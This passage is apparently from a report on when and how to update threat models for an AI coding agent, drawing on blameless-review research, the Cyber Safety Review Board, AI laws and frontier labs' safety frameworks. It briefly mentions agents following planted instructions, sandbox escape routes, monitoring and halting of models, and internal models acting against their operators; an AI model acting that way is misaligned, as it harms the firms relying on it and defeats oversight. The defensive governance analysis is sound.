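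A bigger limitation for the question of blame is that the design can't show how much of the benefit came from leaving out punishment. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted something as a debrief only if its main purpose was to help people improve, without punishing them, so they compared non-punitive reviews with no reviews. They do cite research on performance appraisals in which people who expected punishment were more defensive and less willing to share information. A direct test would randomly assign teams to blameless or ordinary reviews of the same incidents, then count the false assumptions each group found.

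Two samples without a facilitator are too few to show that teams need one, and Keiser and Arthur's larger analysis suggests that the need for one depends on who takes part and what records they have. Despite the disagreement about facilitators, a small firm can start reviews without hiring one.

### Edmondson's hospital units

The best-known evidence about blame itself comes from hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected better-led units to make fewer drug errors, but across eight units, investigators detected more errors where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly.

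Her explanation was that the number of detected errors depends on how many mistakes people make and how willing they are to report them. Suppose staff in one unit make 40 errors and report 75% of them, while staff in another make 60 and report 10%. The first unit will record 30 errors and the second only six. The second unit will look five times safer, although its staff made 50% more errors.

Edmondson had another researcher observe the units and interview staff, without telling him what she had found. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, nurses in the two units that reported the most mistakes saw them as natural and normal to document. The article says the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* contrasts these units with ones where managers punished mistakes. A nurse from one of the punitive units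 said that after an error, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

The study is good evidence that a low count of reported problems can be misleading, but weaker evidence that openness improves safety. With only eight units, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and Edmondson came up with her explanation after seeing the result. Managers who don't punish mistakes may also differ in other ways. The study compared working climates rather than review procedures, so it can't show whether a punitive team would become more open if its firm introduced blameless reviews.

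Edmondson found large differences between units in the same hospital, which suggests that a company-wide policy may not reach every team. Security staff who maintain a threat model might hear about every shortcut from one group of engineers and none from another.

A firm can also expect to learn of more failures when people start to speak more freely. If it uses the number of known failures to estimate the failure rate in the formula for the review interval, its assumptions will seem to be failing faster, although some of the rise will just be failures it used to miss. Reviewing more often would still be reasonable, because the old estimate was too low.

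### How far the evidence applies to security

Of the settings studied, training is the least like threat modeling. Trainees can try something, discuss it (for an average of 18 minutes in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis) and soon find out whether they have improved, but a security team may wait years before anyone tests the assumption it corrected. QIC-WD notes that most rigorous studies took place in training and that researchers need to do more in workplaces.

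Drug errors in hospitals resemble security mistakes in that they happen during ordinary work, under time pressure, and usually pass through several people. Unlike security mistakes, though, they are common enough to count, and patients don't look for weaknesses in the procedure as attackers do. In aviation, thousands of crews do similar work, so a report of one crew's mistake is useful to many others. Firms that run coding agents could learn from each other in the same way, but a published account of a security mistake can also help attackers until every firm has fixed it.

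A training review succeeds if the participants do better next time, but after a threat model review somebody also has to update the text so that people who weren't in the room know what the review found. The interviewees in the Dutch study valued the discussion more than the document, and the meta-analyses mostly measured what such discussions can achieve.

Keiser and Arthur's finding about objective records probably carries over well, since memory is unreliable in any field. Those records matter even more for a coding agent, because a model's later explanation of its actions may have little to do with what caused them. Reviewers need logs of what the agent read and which commands it ran, as well as the version of the threat model in use at the time.

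Figures on how many recommendations security teams carry out would be more direct evidence but are hard to find. *Beyond Threat Model Templates*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a familiar pattern in which a team writes down the protections it needs, a manager cuts some of them when the project runs late, and six months later nobody has checked whether the rest exist or work. The author recommends tracing each threat to a requirement, then to the finished protection and a test of it. A manager who cuts a protection should sign the decision. This is one person's experience, though it fits the Dutch finding that penetration testers kept rediscovering problems the threat model had already listed.

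Losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose a review has an 80% chance of finding the false assumption. If it does, there is an 80% chance that someone corrects the text, then an 80% chance that the team builds the new protection, and an 80% chance that it works. The chance of getting all the way through is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

A firm can easily measure some of this by counting how many of its recommendations it has finished after six months and how many pass a test. If it has finished only a third, better interviews at the start of each review won't help much.

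### Weak fixes and hindsight

Critics of root-cause analysis, the formal search for an incident's underlying causes, complain that it often ends in a weak fix such as a training course or a reminder. These fixes are cheap and don't require another department to do anything, but they tend to leave the cause in place. For example, Priya would still have been five hours a day short if she had been told to read more carefully.

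Edmondson's later work with Anita Tucker shows how strong the pull towards quick fixes can be. Tucker observed 26 nurses at hospitals that had a reputation for good nursing. The nurses met a problem, such as a missing drug or broken equipment, almost every hour. In 93% of cases they found a way round it and carried on. In the other 7% they told someone who might be able to deal with the cause, and the researchers counted even a brief mention. The nurses were skilled and well motivated, but they had no time, and their profession admired people who coped on their own.

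Leaving out blame doesn't solve this, because nobody was threatening to punish the nurses for reporting a missing drug. The review also needs a rule about fixes, such as rejecting any fix that depends only on people being more careful, unless the team can say what will give them the time or information to do it.

Hindsight bias, also called creeping determinism, is another problem. *Keeping a journal to fight creeping determinism*, a blog post on Etsy's reviews, suggests writing things down at the time. A dated assumption register can serve the same purpose, because it shows what the team believed before the incident and on what evidence.

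It also helps to look at decisions that turned out well. Kim Adcock, head of radiology at Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, used years of records to show each doctor how often they missed a tumour on a breast scan. Even experts miss 10–15%, so a single mistake is little evidence about the person who made it. In the invented incident, Tom had seen 12 alerts about public files, all harmless. A standard estimate of the chance of something that has never happened in n tries is 1/(n + 2), which gives 1/14, or about 7%. Tom's expectation of a false alarm was reasonable. Closing the alert without opening the files was less reasonable, because a 7% chance of a leak would justify two minutes of looking. This judgement is fair to Tom because it uses only what he could have known on 4 March, and it still gives the firm something to change.

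### Discipline and lawyers

Some people worry that "blameless" means nobody is responsible for anything. The usual reply is to separate learning from discipline. *Keeping a journal to fight creeping determinism* quotes Etsy's definition of a just culture as an effort to balance safety and accountability. Code for America uses the term "forward-looking accountability". In practice, people who made an honest mistake owe a full account of it and may have to help with the repair. If somebody sold the firm's code or sabotaged a server, managers should deal with that in a separate process and gather their own evidence for it.

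The separation works only to the extent that people believe in it. If the same manager leads the review in March and decides on promotions in April, engineers will choose their words carefully. The firm also has to say in advance what would count as misconduct, because a definition written after the incident will look like a way to blame someone.

A blameless review can protect senior people more than junior ones. Priya's 40 seconds are in the log, but there may be no record of the decision to let the agent propose eight times as many changes without adding reviewers. A review can ask why that decision made sense at the time without accusing anyone. If it doesn't ask, it will miss the most useful assumption to find, that checking would keep up with the agent's output.

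Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods argue in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that legal privilege also discourages companies from learning from breaches. Privilege lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. To protect it, lawyers often take charge of the investigation after a breach. They may tell the investigators not to put recommendations in writing, or restrict who in the company can see the findings. They do this because customers who sue could use a frank report against the company.

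The owner of the threat model may then never learn which assumption failed. A partial solution is for the lawyers to keep the account of the incident while the engineers receive only the corrected entry, such as "the controller assigns labels from the list of changed files". The corrected entry omits the reasoning, so a later reader might undo the change, but it is much better than leaving the false assumption in place. The firm should agree on this arrangement before an incident, when nobody is afraid of a particular lawsuit.

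### Independent inquiry and the Cyber Safety Review Board

A company that reviews itself knows its own systems, but it also has a stake in what the review finds. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) discussed the explanations given for a run of failures in November 2026 at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency. He called them self-serving, even if some were accurate, and wanted an independent body to check them. The United States used to have such a body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose questions had led Microsoft to correct its account of how it lost a signing key.

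President Biden ordered the Board's creation in 2021, loosely modelling it on the National Transportation Safety Board. According to *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* by CISA, the US agency that helps organisations defend their networks, the Board's recommendations had a direct path to the President. The Board finished three reviews, covering a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, a hacking group called Lapsus$, and the Microsoft intrusion.

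In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025) considers the Microsoft review the Board's greatest success, because the company's chief executive responded by telling all staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The Board had publicly criticised Microsoft's security culture, so blaming an organisation may sometimes get results. But Greene helped to build the Board, leading the team that drafted Biden's order and later joining as a member, so he may not be impartial. The chief executive's instruction also doesn't show that security improved.

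He acknowledges the Board's weaknesses. Members often had to step aside from a review because they had links to the companies involved. The Board couldn't force anyone to cooperate, and he would give it a limited power to do so. He thinks tying it so closely to CISA was perhaps the biggest mistake. During the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against telephone companies, victims worried that whatever they told CISA would reach the Board. Some were more comfortable talking to criminal investigators. Greene spent weeks reassuring the victims. Organisations, like nurses, hold back when they think an honest account might be used against them.

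In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the members of every advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security, including the Board, which was still investigating Salt Typhoon. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a memo that gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". In SecurityInfoWatch's *Trump administration disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, John Cusimano, who works on the security of industrial equipment, doubted that the Board had gained much traction, but Barnabi's *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* reports that senators including Mark Warner wanted it re-established.

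According to Greene, the order that created the Board was still in force in September 2025, but the Board had no members. On 20 November 2026, Rosenzweig wrote that the country still had no such body. Two days earlier, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives had introduced a bill to create one. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, linked the bill to the recent outages.

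Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes a bill to create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board, which would look for root causes and recommend changes. The board would have no power to regulate or punish, and its reviews wouldn't assign legal liability, which brings it close to the blameless model. But the bill would put it inside CISA, the arrangement Greene regrets. He suggested the Office of the National Cyber Director instead, though by November 2026 that office had no director.

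Even a well-designed board would examine very few incidents. The old board completed three reviews in three years, and Greene thinks a board should take only cases with serious national consequences, and only after the incident is over. The old board's Microsoft report came out about nine months after the intrusion was discovered. A firm can't wait that long to correct its threat model, but it can treat each published report as an event trigger and check whether its model relies on the same assumption.

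A firm can get some independence in reviewing its own incidents by asking someone from another team to lead the review. That person won't have approved the original threat model and has less reason to defend it. If the incident harmed outsiders, or if senior managers made the decisions in question, someone from another team probably isn't independent enough, and the firm should bring in a reviewer whose career doesn't depend on the findings.

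## Standards, laws and company policies: review dates and triggers

A firm can base its review schedule on security standards, AI laws and AI companies' policies, most of which set both review dates and triggers. The larger differences between them are in how clearly they define a trigger, who decides that one has been met, and whether outsiders see the result.

### General security standards

In US federal agencies, a senior official has to authorise each computer system by formally accepting the risk of running it. NIST SP 800-37, the government's guide to this process, provides for authorisation both at set intervals and in response to events. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, calls for risk assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. PCI DSS 4, the payment card industry's standard, relies on yearly reviews.

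ISO 27001 lets each organisation choose its review interval and decide which changes are "significant". A bank and a ten-person firm can therefore use the same standard, but a firm that rarely calls a change significant can meet it with very few reviews. A yearly deadline is unambiguous, though a year may be too long if assumptions fail often.

### Events that should prompt an update

Kohnfelder and Shostack think the best time to plan future updates is when a firm publishes its threat model. They list nine occasions for an update, including new features, security incidents and a periodic review, such as a yearly one. Some of the others are easier to overlook:

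- The firm loses a sale because the customer was worried about security.
- A known way of misusing a feature becomes common, perhaps because somebody has written a script for it.
- The surrounding software changes. Their example is Microsoft Recall, which started to record messages that otherwise existed only in encrypted form.
- Users turn out to know less than the designers hoped, as can happen when software for experts reaches the general public.
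- An attack on somebody else's product uses a new tactic. They suggest asking, "Could this kind of attack work against us?"

Each of these comes to a different department first. Sales staff hear why the firm lost a customer, and support staff see what users get wrong, but neither group may know that the threat model exists. The list reflects the judgement of two experienced people. It doesn't assign anybody to watch for each event, so a firm that adopts it has to do so itself.

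Trail of Bits ties threat model updates to design changes. Whenever a developer proposes a significant change, a responsible person has to investigate and record its security implications before anyone merges it. To help decide whether to update the threat model, the team asks whether the change adds a component, a trust zone (an area inside a trust boundary), a threat actor, or a connection between zones.

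These questions would catch some of the events in the coding agent's register. Letting customers post bug reports adds a threat actor, and a new route out of the sandbox adds a connection. Switching on uploads at the package mirror only adds a data flow to an existing connection, so a hurried engineer could miss it. Automatic merging removes a check, so it adds nothing to the diagram. When the provider updates its model or its terms, nobody at the firm proposes a change, so the questions are never asked.

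To limit the work while the design is still changing, Trail of Bits recommends maintaining only the threat model's trust zones, threat actors, connections between zones and security assumptions. The full list of components can wait until the system is stable.

A team can automate some of this. If it stores the threat model as text files beside the code, a program can compare the listed components with the real ones after every change. Trail of Bits also suggests writing custom rules, a service it sells, to check that the code and settings enforce the threat model's protections. For the coding agent, a nightly program could try to open an outside connection from the sandbox, upload a file to the mirror, and merge a harmless change without approval.

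These checks would cover much of the second, third and fourth assumptions, but they can't verify what a contract requires or whether a reviewer paid attention. They would also raise false alarms, as Tan and colleagues' documentation checker did. If a program redraws the whole diagram, the diagram may be accurate and recently dated while the decisions in the threat model are still based on the old design.

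### Government codes and laws for AI

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but it marks each provision as a requirement ("shall") or a recommendation ("should"). It only recommends reviewing a threat model regularly, but it requires action when certain events occur. Organisations that follow the Code must deal with any security risks that arise when they add or change a setting, and must re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

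The Code also recommends keeping a log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives to a model. This would help the firm with the coding agent, because new instructions can change what the agent does without changing the diagram. Another recommendation is that developers suggest a review frequency in their documentation, which would give customers a starting point.

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but companies can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. A company that signs up has to adopt a framework, which is a document describing how it assesses and reduces large-scale risks. It must reassess this framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework is no longer adequate or that its staff aren't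 following it. The examples of such grounds are:

- a material change in how the company develops models, if this could make a risk unacceptable;
- serious incidents or near misses, involving its own models or similar ones, that suggest a risk is unacceptable;
- a material change in the risks themselves, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective or a model has gained new capabilities.

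The second ground is broader than many firms' own rules because it includes near misses and other companies' models. OpenAI's experience in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack shows why near misses should be included.

During the assessment, the company must judge whether the framework suits its current models and its plans for the next 12 months. It must also record each time it broke its own rules, and why. The owner of a threat model could copy this second step by asking which protections people have stopped using since the last review.

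The Code also requires companies to prepare for change between assessments. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin (a hedge, in the terms of assumption-based planning) for capability gains after the assessment and for safeguards that stop working.

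Companies choose many of the details themselves, including the trigger points for lighter tests between full assessments. These might depend on time, training compute or how many users have access. They send the EU's AI Office the full text of each framework update within five business days, and a changelog has to explain how and why the framework changed.

The independent experts who led the drafting suggested reviewing the Code itself about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. They also warned that an assumption in the AI Act was becoming outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models had reached that level when the Act passed, but estimates suggested that hundreds would within a few years. The experts complained that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow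 developments at the frontier, so the regulator could miss changes that should trigger a review.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, according to CIO Dive. New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers of the most advanced models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines elements of the EU Code and the California act in a sample document for an imaginary developer.

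### What the developers promise

AI companies' policies set triggers for testing a model again and separate triggers for revising the policy.

Anthropic's earlier policies are an example of the first kind. According to *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety practices by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the policies required full testing of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer reviewed the results and decided whether the model needed stronger safeguards.

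A compute trigger adjusts to the pace of development. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, the time it takes to quadruple is

months = 12 × ln 4 / ln g

If compute grows fourfold a year, the compute trigger goes off once a year, and if it grows sixteenfold, every six months. With continuous fine-tuning, the six-month limit comes first unless growth is faster than sixteenfold. Compute measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, so the compute trigger can miss a new tool that makes an agent more dangerous without any training.

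In February 2026, Anthropic replaced these intervals with risk reports in version 3 of its policy. Risk reports suit agents better because they can cover changes in a model's tools, access and safeguards as well as its training. But if the company publishes the numbers, outsiders can check a fourfold increase more easily than a written judgement about risk.

Google DeepMind uses capability levels to trigger reviews. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that when a model reaches a critical level, staff must review a safety case before the company releases the model. A safety case is a detailed argument, with evidence, that safeguards have made the risks manageable. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company also reviews large-scale internal use, because a model can do harm before its release. Flynn and colleagues expect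 the framework to change with new research, outside comments and experience, but they give no date for the next revision.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets a schedule for meeting the new legal duties. OpenAI will assess the framework at least every 12 months, taking into account changes in law, model capabilities and safeguards, as well as incidents elsewhere in the industry. Its safety, security and legal leaders can propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material changes to two boards or board committees and publishes a changelog within 30 days.

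OpenAI has a shorter interval for the reports it writes on individual models under the EU Code. Every six months, it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. A serious incident or a material change in a model's capabilities or use can also require an update at any time.

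The last exception makes sense when the new model arrives on time, because its own report will soon matter more. But the clause sets no new deadline if the release slips, as can happen: OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026. A firm that postpones a threat model review because a redesign is coming should set a date for the review to go ahead even if the redesign isn't finished.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes another kind of trigger. Models now need a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Employees' agents can reach more systems, so the company has to rely more on the model's own behaviour. Separate reviews make sense because a safeguard that was good enough at one stage may not be at the next, even if the model is identical.

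The table compares the main rules. Several concern tests or company-wide policies rather than threat models, but a firm could use any of the triggers to prompt a threat model review.

| Source | Longest interval | Main triggers | Who decides | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohnfelder and Shostack | Periodic, such as a year | Eight kinds of event | Left to the firm | The published threat model |
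| Trail of Bits | None | A significant design change | A responsible person | Left to the firm |
| UK government | "Regular" | New settings or a new model | Developer or operator | Users hear of model updates in advance |
| European Commission | 12 months | Changed methods or risks, serious incidents, near misses | The company | The AI Office sees the full framework |
| Anthropic, in 2025 | Six months of fine-tuning | Fourfold effective compute | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | The policy |
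| Flynn and colleagues | None in the announcement | A critical capability level | Not in the announcement | The framework |
| OpenAI, governance framework | 12 months, or six for some model reports | Changes in law, capabilities or safeguards, and incidents | Legal department, with board oversight | A changelog within 30 days |
| OpenAI, stage reviews | None | A move to the next stage | Safety reviewers, sometimes with senior advisers | A general description |

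### Where OpenAI's rewrite stands

OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework alongside the new governance framework, and OpenAI (2026) called the older one "the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI (2023) introduced the Preparedness Framework as "a living document", and the company revised it in April 2025.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and, according to the company, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI made the decision because of the attack on Hugging Face and because test results suggested that Astra might have reached the framework's Critical level for hacking.

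No new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December. When OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, it applied the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 update. On 16 November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described the framework as in use and didn't mention a new version. The April 2025 text is probably still in force, three and a half months after OpenAI said it needed replacing.

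OpenAI's practice now goes beyond this text. Constantin reports that new monitoring covers every token during much of the company's training and adds about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop research models from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order. But the slow response to the September alert showed that being able to stop models faster helps only if somebody decides to do it.

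It's better for a company to adopt new measures before its policy requires them than to fall short of the policy. But if a measure appears only in a blog post, the company can drop it without revising any policy, and outsiders can't easily tell which of the new measures are commitments.

There is also some doubt about who maintains the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The Head of Preparedness is one of the people who can propose changes to the governance framework, so whether the team still exists affects who would notice an outdated rule.

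On 1 December, OpenAI proposed that companies across the industry should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. It would define the limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that different laboratories' perplexity scores are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. An agent could therefore become much better at hacking without triggering this requirement. Using perplexity together with other tests, as OpenAI proposes, would reduce this risk.

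### Promises and the record

| Date | Revision | Public reason | Effect on commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | More capable models | Added some risks and dropped one |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 | Research, outside experts and experience | Added risks |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | Spotting less extreme risks sooner | Added earlier warning levels |
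| May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | New laws | Added dates and reporting duties |
| August 2026 | Rewrite of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (announced only) | An incident and a capability result | Unknown until publication |

None of these reasons is a scheduled review. OpenAI replaced its first framework after 16 months and announced the rewrite of its second after another 16. Google DeepMind added to its third version in less than seven months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy to May 2025, about nine months before version 3.

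The duties are too new for this record to show whether companies will keep to yearly dates. California's act took effect at the start of 2026, so OpenAI's first yearly assessment under it isn't due until the start of 2027. The record does suggest that companies revise their policies in response to events. In August, a capability result triggered a response within hours, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared the day after staff concluded that they couldn't rule out a Critical level for Astra.

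Publishing a revision also takes longer than deciding that one is necessary. A company can pause a training run in a day, but a new policy needs agreement from several departments. The company can avoid some of this delay by adding a dated note to its threat model as soon as an assumption fails and rewriting the analysis later.

### Learning or moving the standard

A company may revise its rules often because it is learning or because the rules have become inconvenient, and OpenAI's April 2025 revision contains evidence for both explanations.

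The revision arguably reflected learning, because the new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered risks the old one had neglected. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from ailabwatch, called the new version clearly better than the first. The new version paid much more attention to the risk that models used inside the company might act against their operators' wishes. The Hugging Face attack later showed why internal use mattered, because the models involved had not yet been released.

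OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion, one of its four original risk categories, is the main evidence that standards change. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing. Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. At least one of the two companies has probably misjudged this risk, although they define it differently.

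The rule for releasing models also changed. Under the 2023 version, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to release a model with High capabilities if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. The two rules could lead to the same decision, since the old score also depended on judgement. But ailabwatch objected that the new version said too little about how sure the company had to be.

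The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This event trigger can loosen a rule, but it is public, so other people can check whether the event has happened and what OpenAI did in response.

Timing helps to tell the two readings apart. Outsiders have good reason to be suspicious if a company changes a rule after learning that its next model would break that rule. The August announcement looked awkward because OpenAI was rewriting the framework while Astra was close to a threshold. But OpenAI then applied the old threshold, declared that Astra had crossed it and added safeguards. A company that only wanted to escape the rule could have published a looser one first.

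Publishing the old text and the reason for each change also helps, and the EU Code requires part of this. Readers can then work out what the old rule would have required in the latest case. If a company changed a rule because it learned something, it should be able to say what it learned.

The same problem can arise inside a firm. If the coding agent's fourth assumption fails, somebody can make the threat model accurate again by changing "a person checks every merge" to "a person checks some merges". The team in the invented incident also narrowed the rule. The new rule was looser on paper but stricter in practice, because reviewers could now keep up and the team had redone the analysis of the changes the rule no longer covered. Without that analysis, the team would only have lowered the standard to match what people were already doing.

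### A trigger table for the coding agent

The numbers in the trigger table below refer to entries in the coding agent's register: (1) who writes what the agent reads, (2) internet access, (3) the mirror, (4) checks on merges, (5) the provider's handling of code and (6) the model's behaviour.

The deadlines depend on who controls the event. If the firm makes the change itself, it can finish the review first. If the change comes from outside, the threat model may already be stale by the time anyone hears about it, so the deadline should be short but leave enough time to get the right person. In the review interval example, relying on a stale threat model had an expected loss of $32,000 a year, or about $88 a day. At that rate, waiting a week costs about $600, so most outside events can wait a few days. That average no longer applies once somebody is exploiting the false assumption, so incidents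 have the shortest deadline.

The firm is imaginary, so the entries list departments. A real table should name a person and a deputy for each row. Notices from the provider should go to an address they both read, as well as to whoever pays the bill.

| Event | Re-read | Who does it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody proposes a new tool, data source, memory or permission for the agent | 1, 2 and 5 | The engineer proposing it, with Security | Before merging or switching it on |
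| The sandbox, firewall or mirror changes | 2 and 3, with a connection test and a trial upload | Infrastructure | Before the agent uses the changed system |
| A team wants to change the merge rules | 4 | Engineering | Before the change |
| The typical review time falls below two minutes | 4 | Engineering | Within a week |
| The provider announces a new model version | 6, then 1 and 3, because the new model may follow planted instructions more often or find flaws in the mirror | Security | Before the firm switches to it |
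| The weekly tests suggest a silent model update | 6, then 1 and 3 | Security | Within two working days, with merging paused until then |
| The provider changes its terms, subcontractors or owner | 5 | Legal | Before the change takes effect, or the same day if it already has |
| The firm changes provider | All six | Security, with every owner | 5 before sending real code, 6 before the agent proposes real changes, and the rest by the day of the switch |
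| A public test shows that models can do something the register rules out | 3 and 6, plus any entry about attackers' abilities | Security | Within a week |
| Another firm reports an incident in a similar system | Whichever assumption failed there | Security | Within two working days |
| The firm has an incident or a near miss | Every assumption that people relied on | Somebody from another team | Stop the agent at once, re-read within a day and finish the review within two weeks |
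| Six months pass since the last full review | All six, and a search for unwritten ones | Somebody who didn't write the threat model | On the scheduled date |
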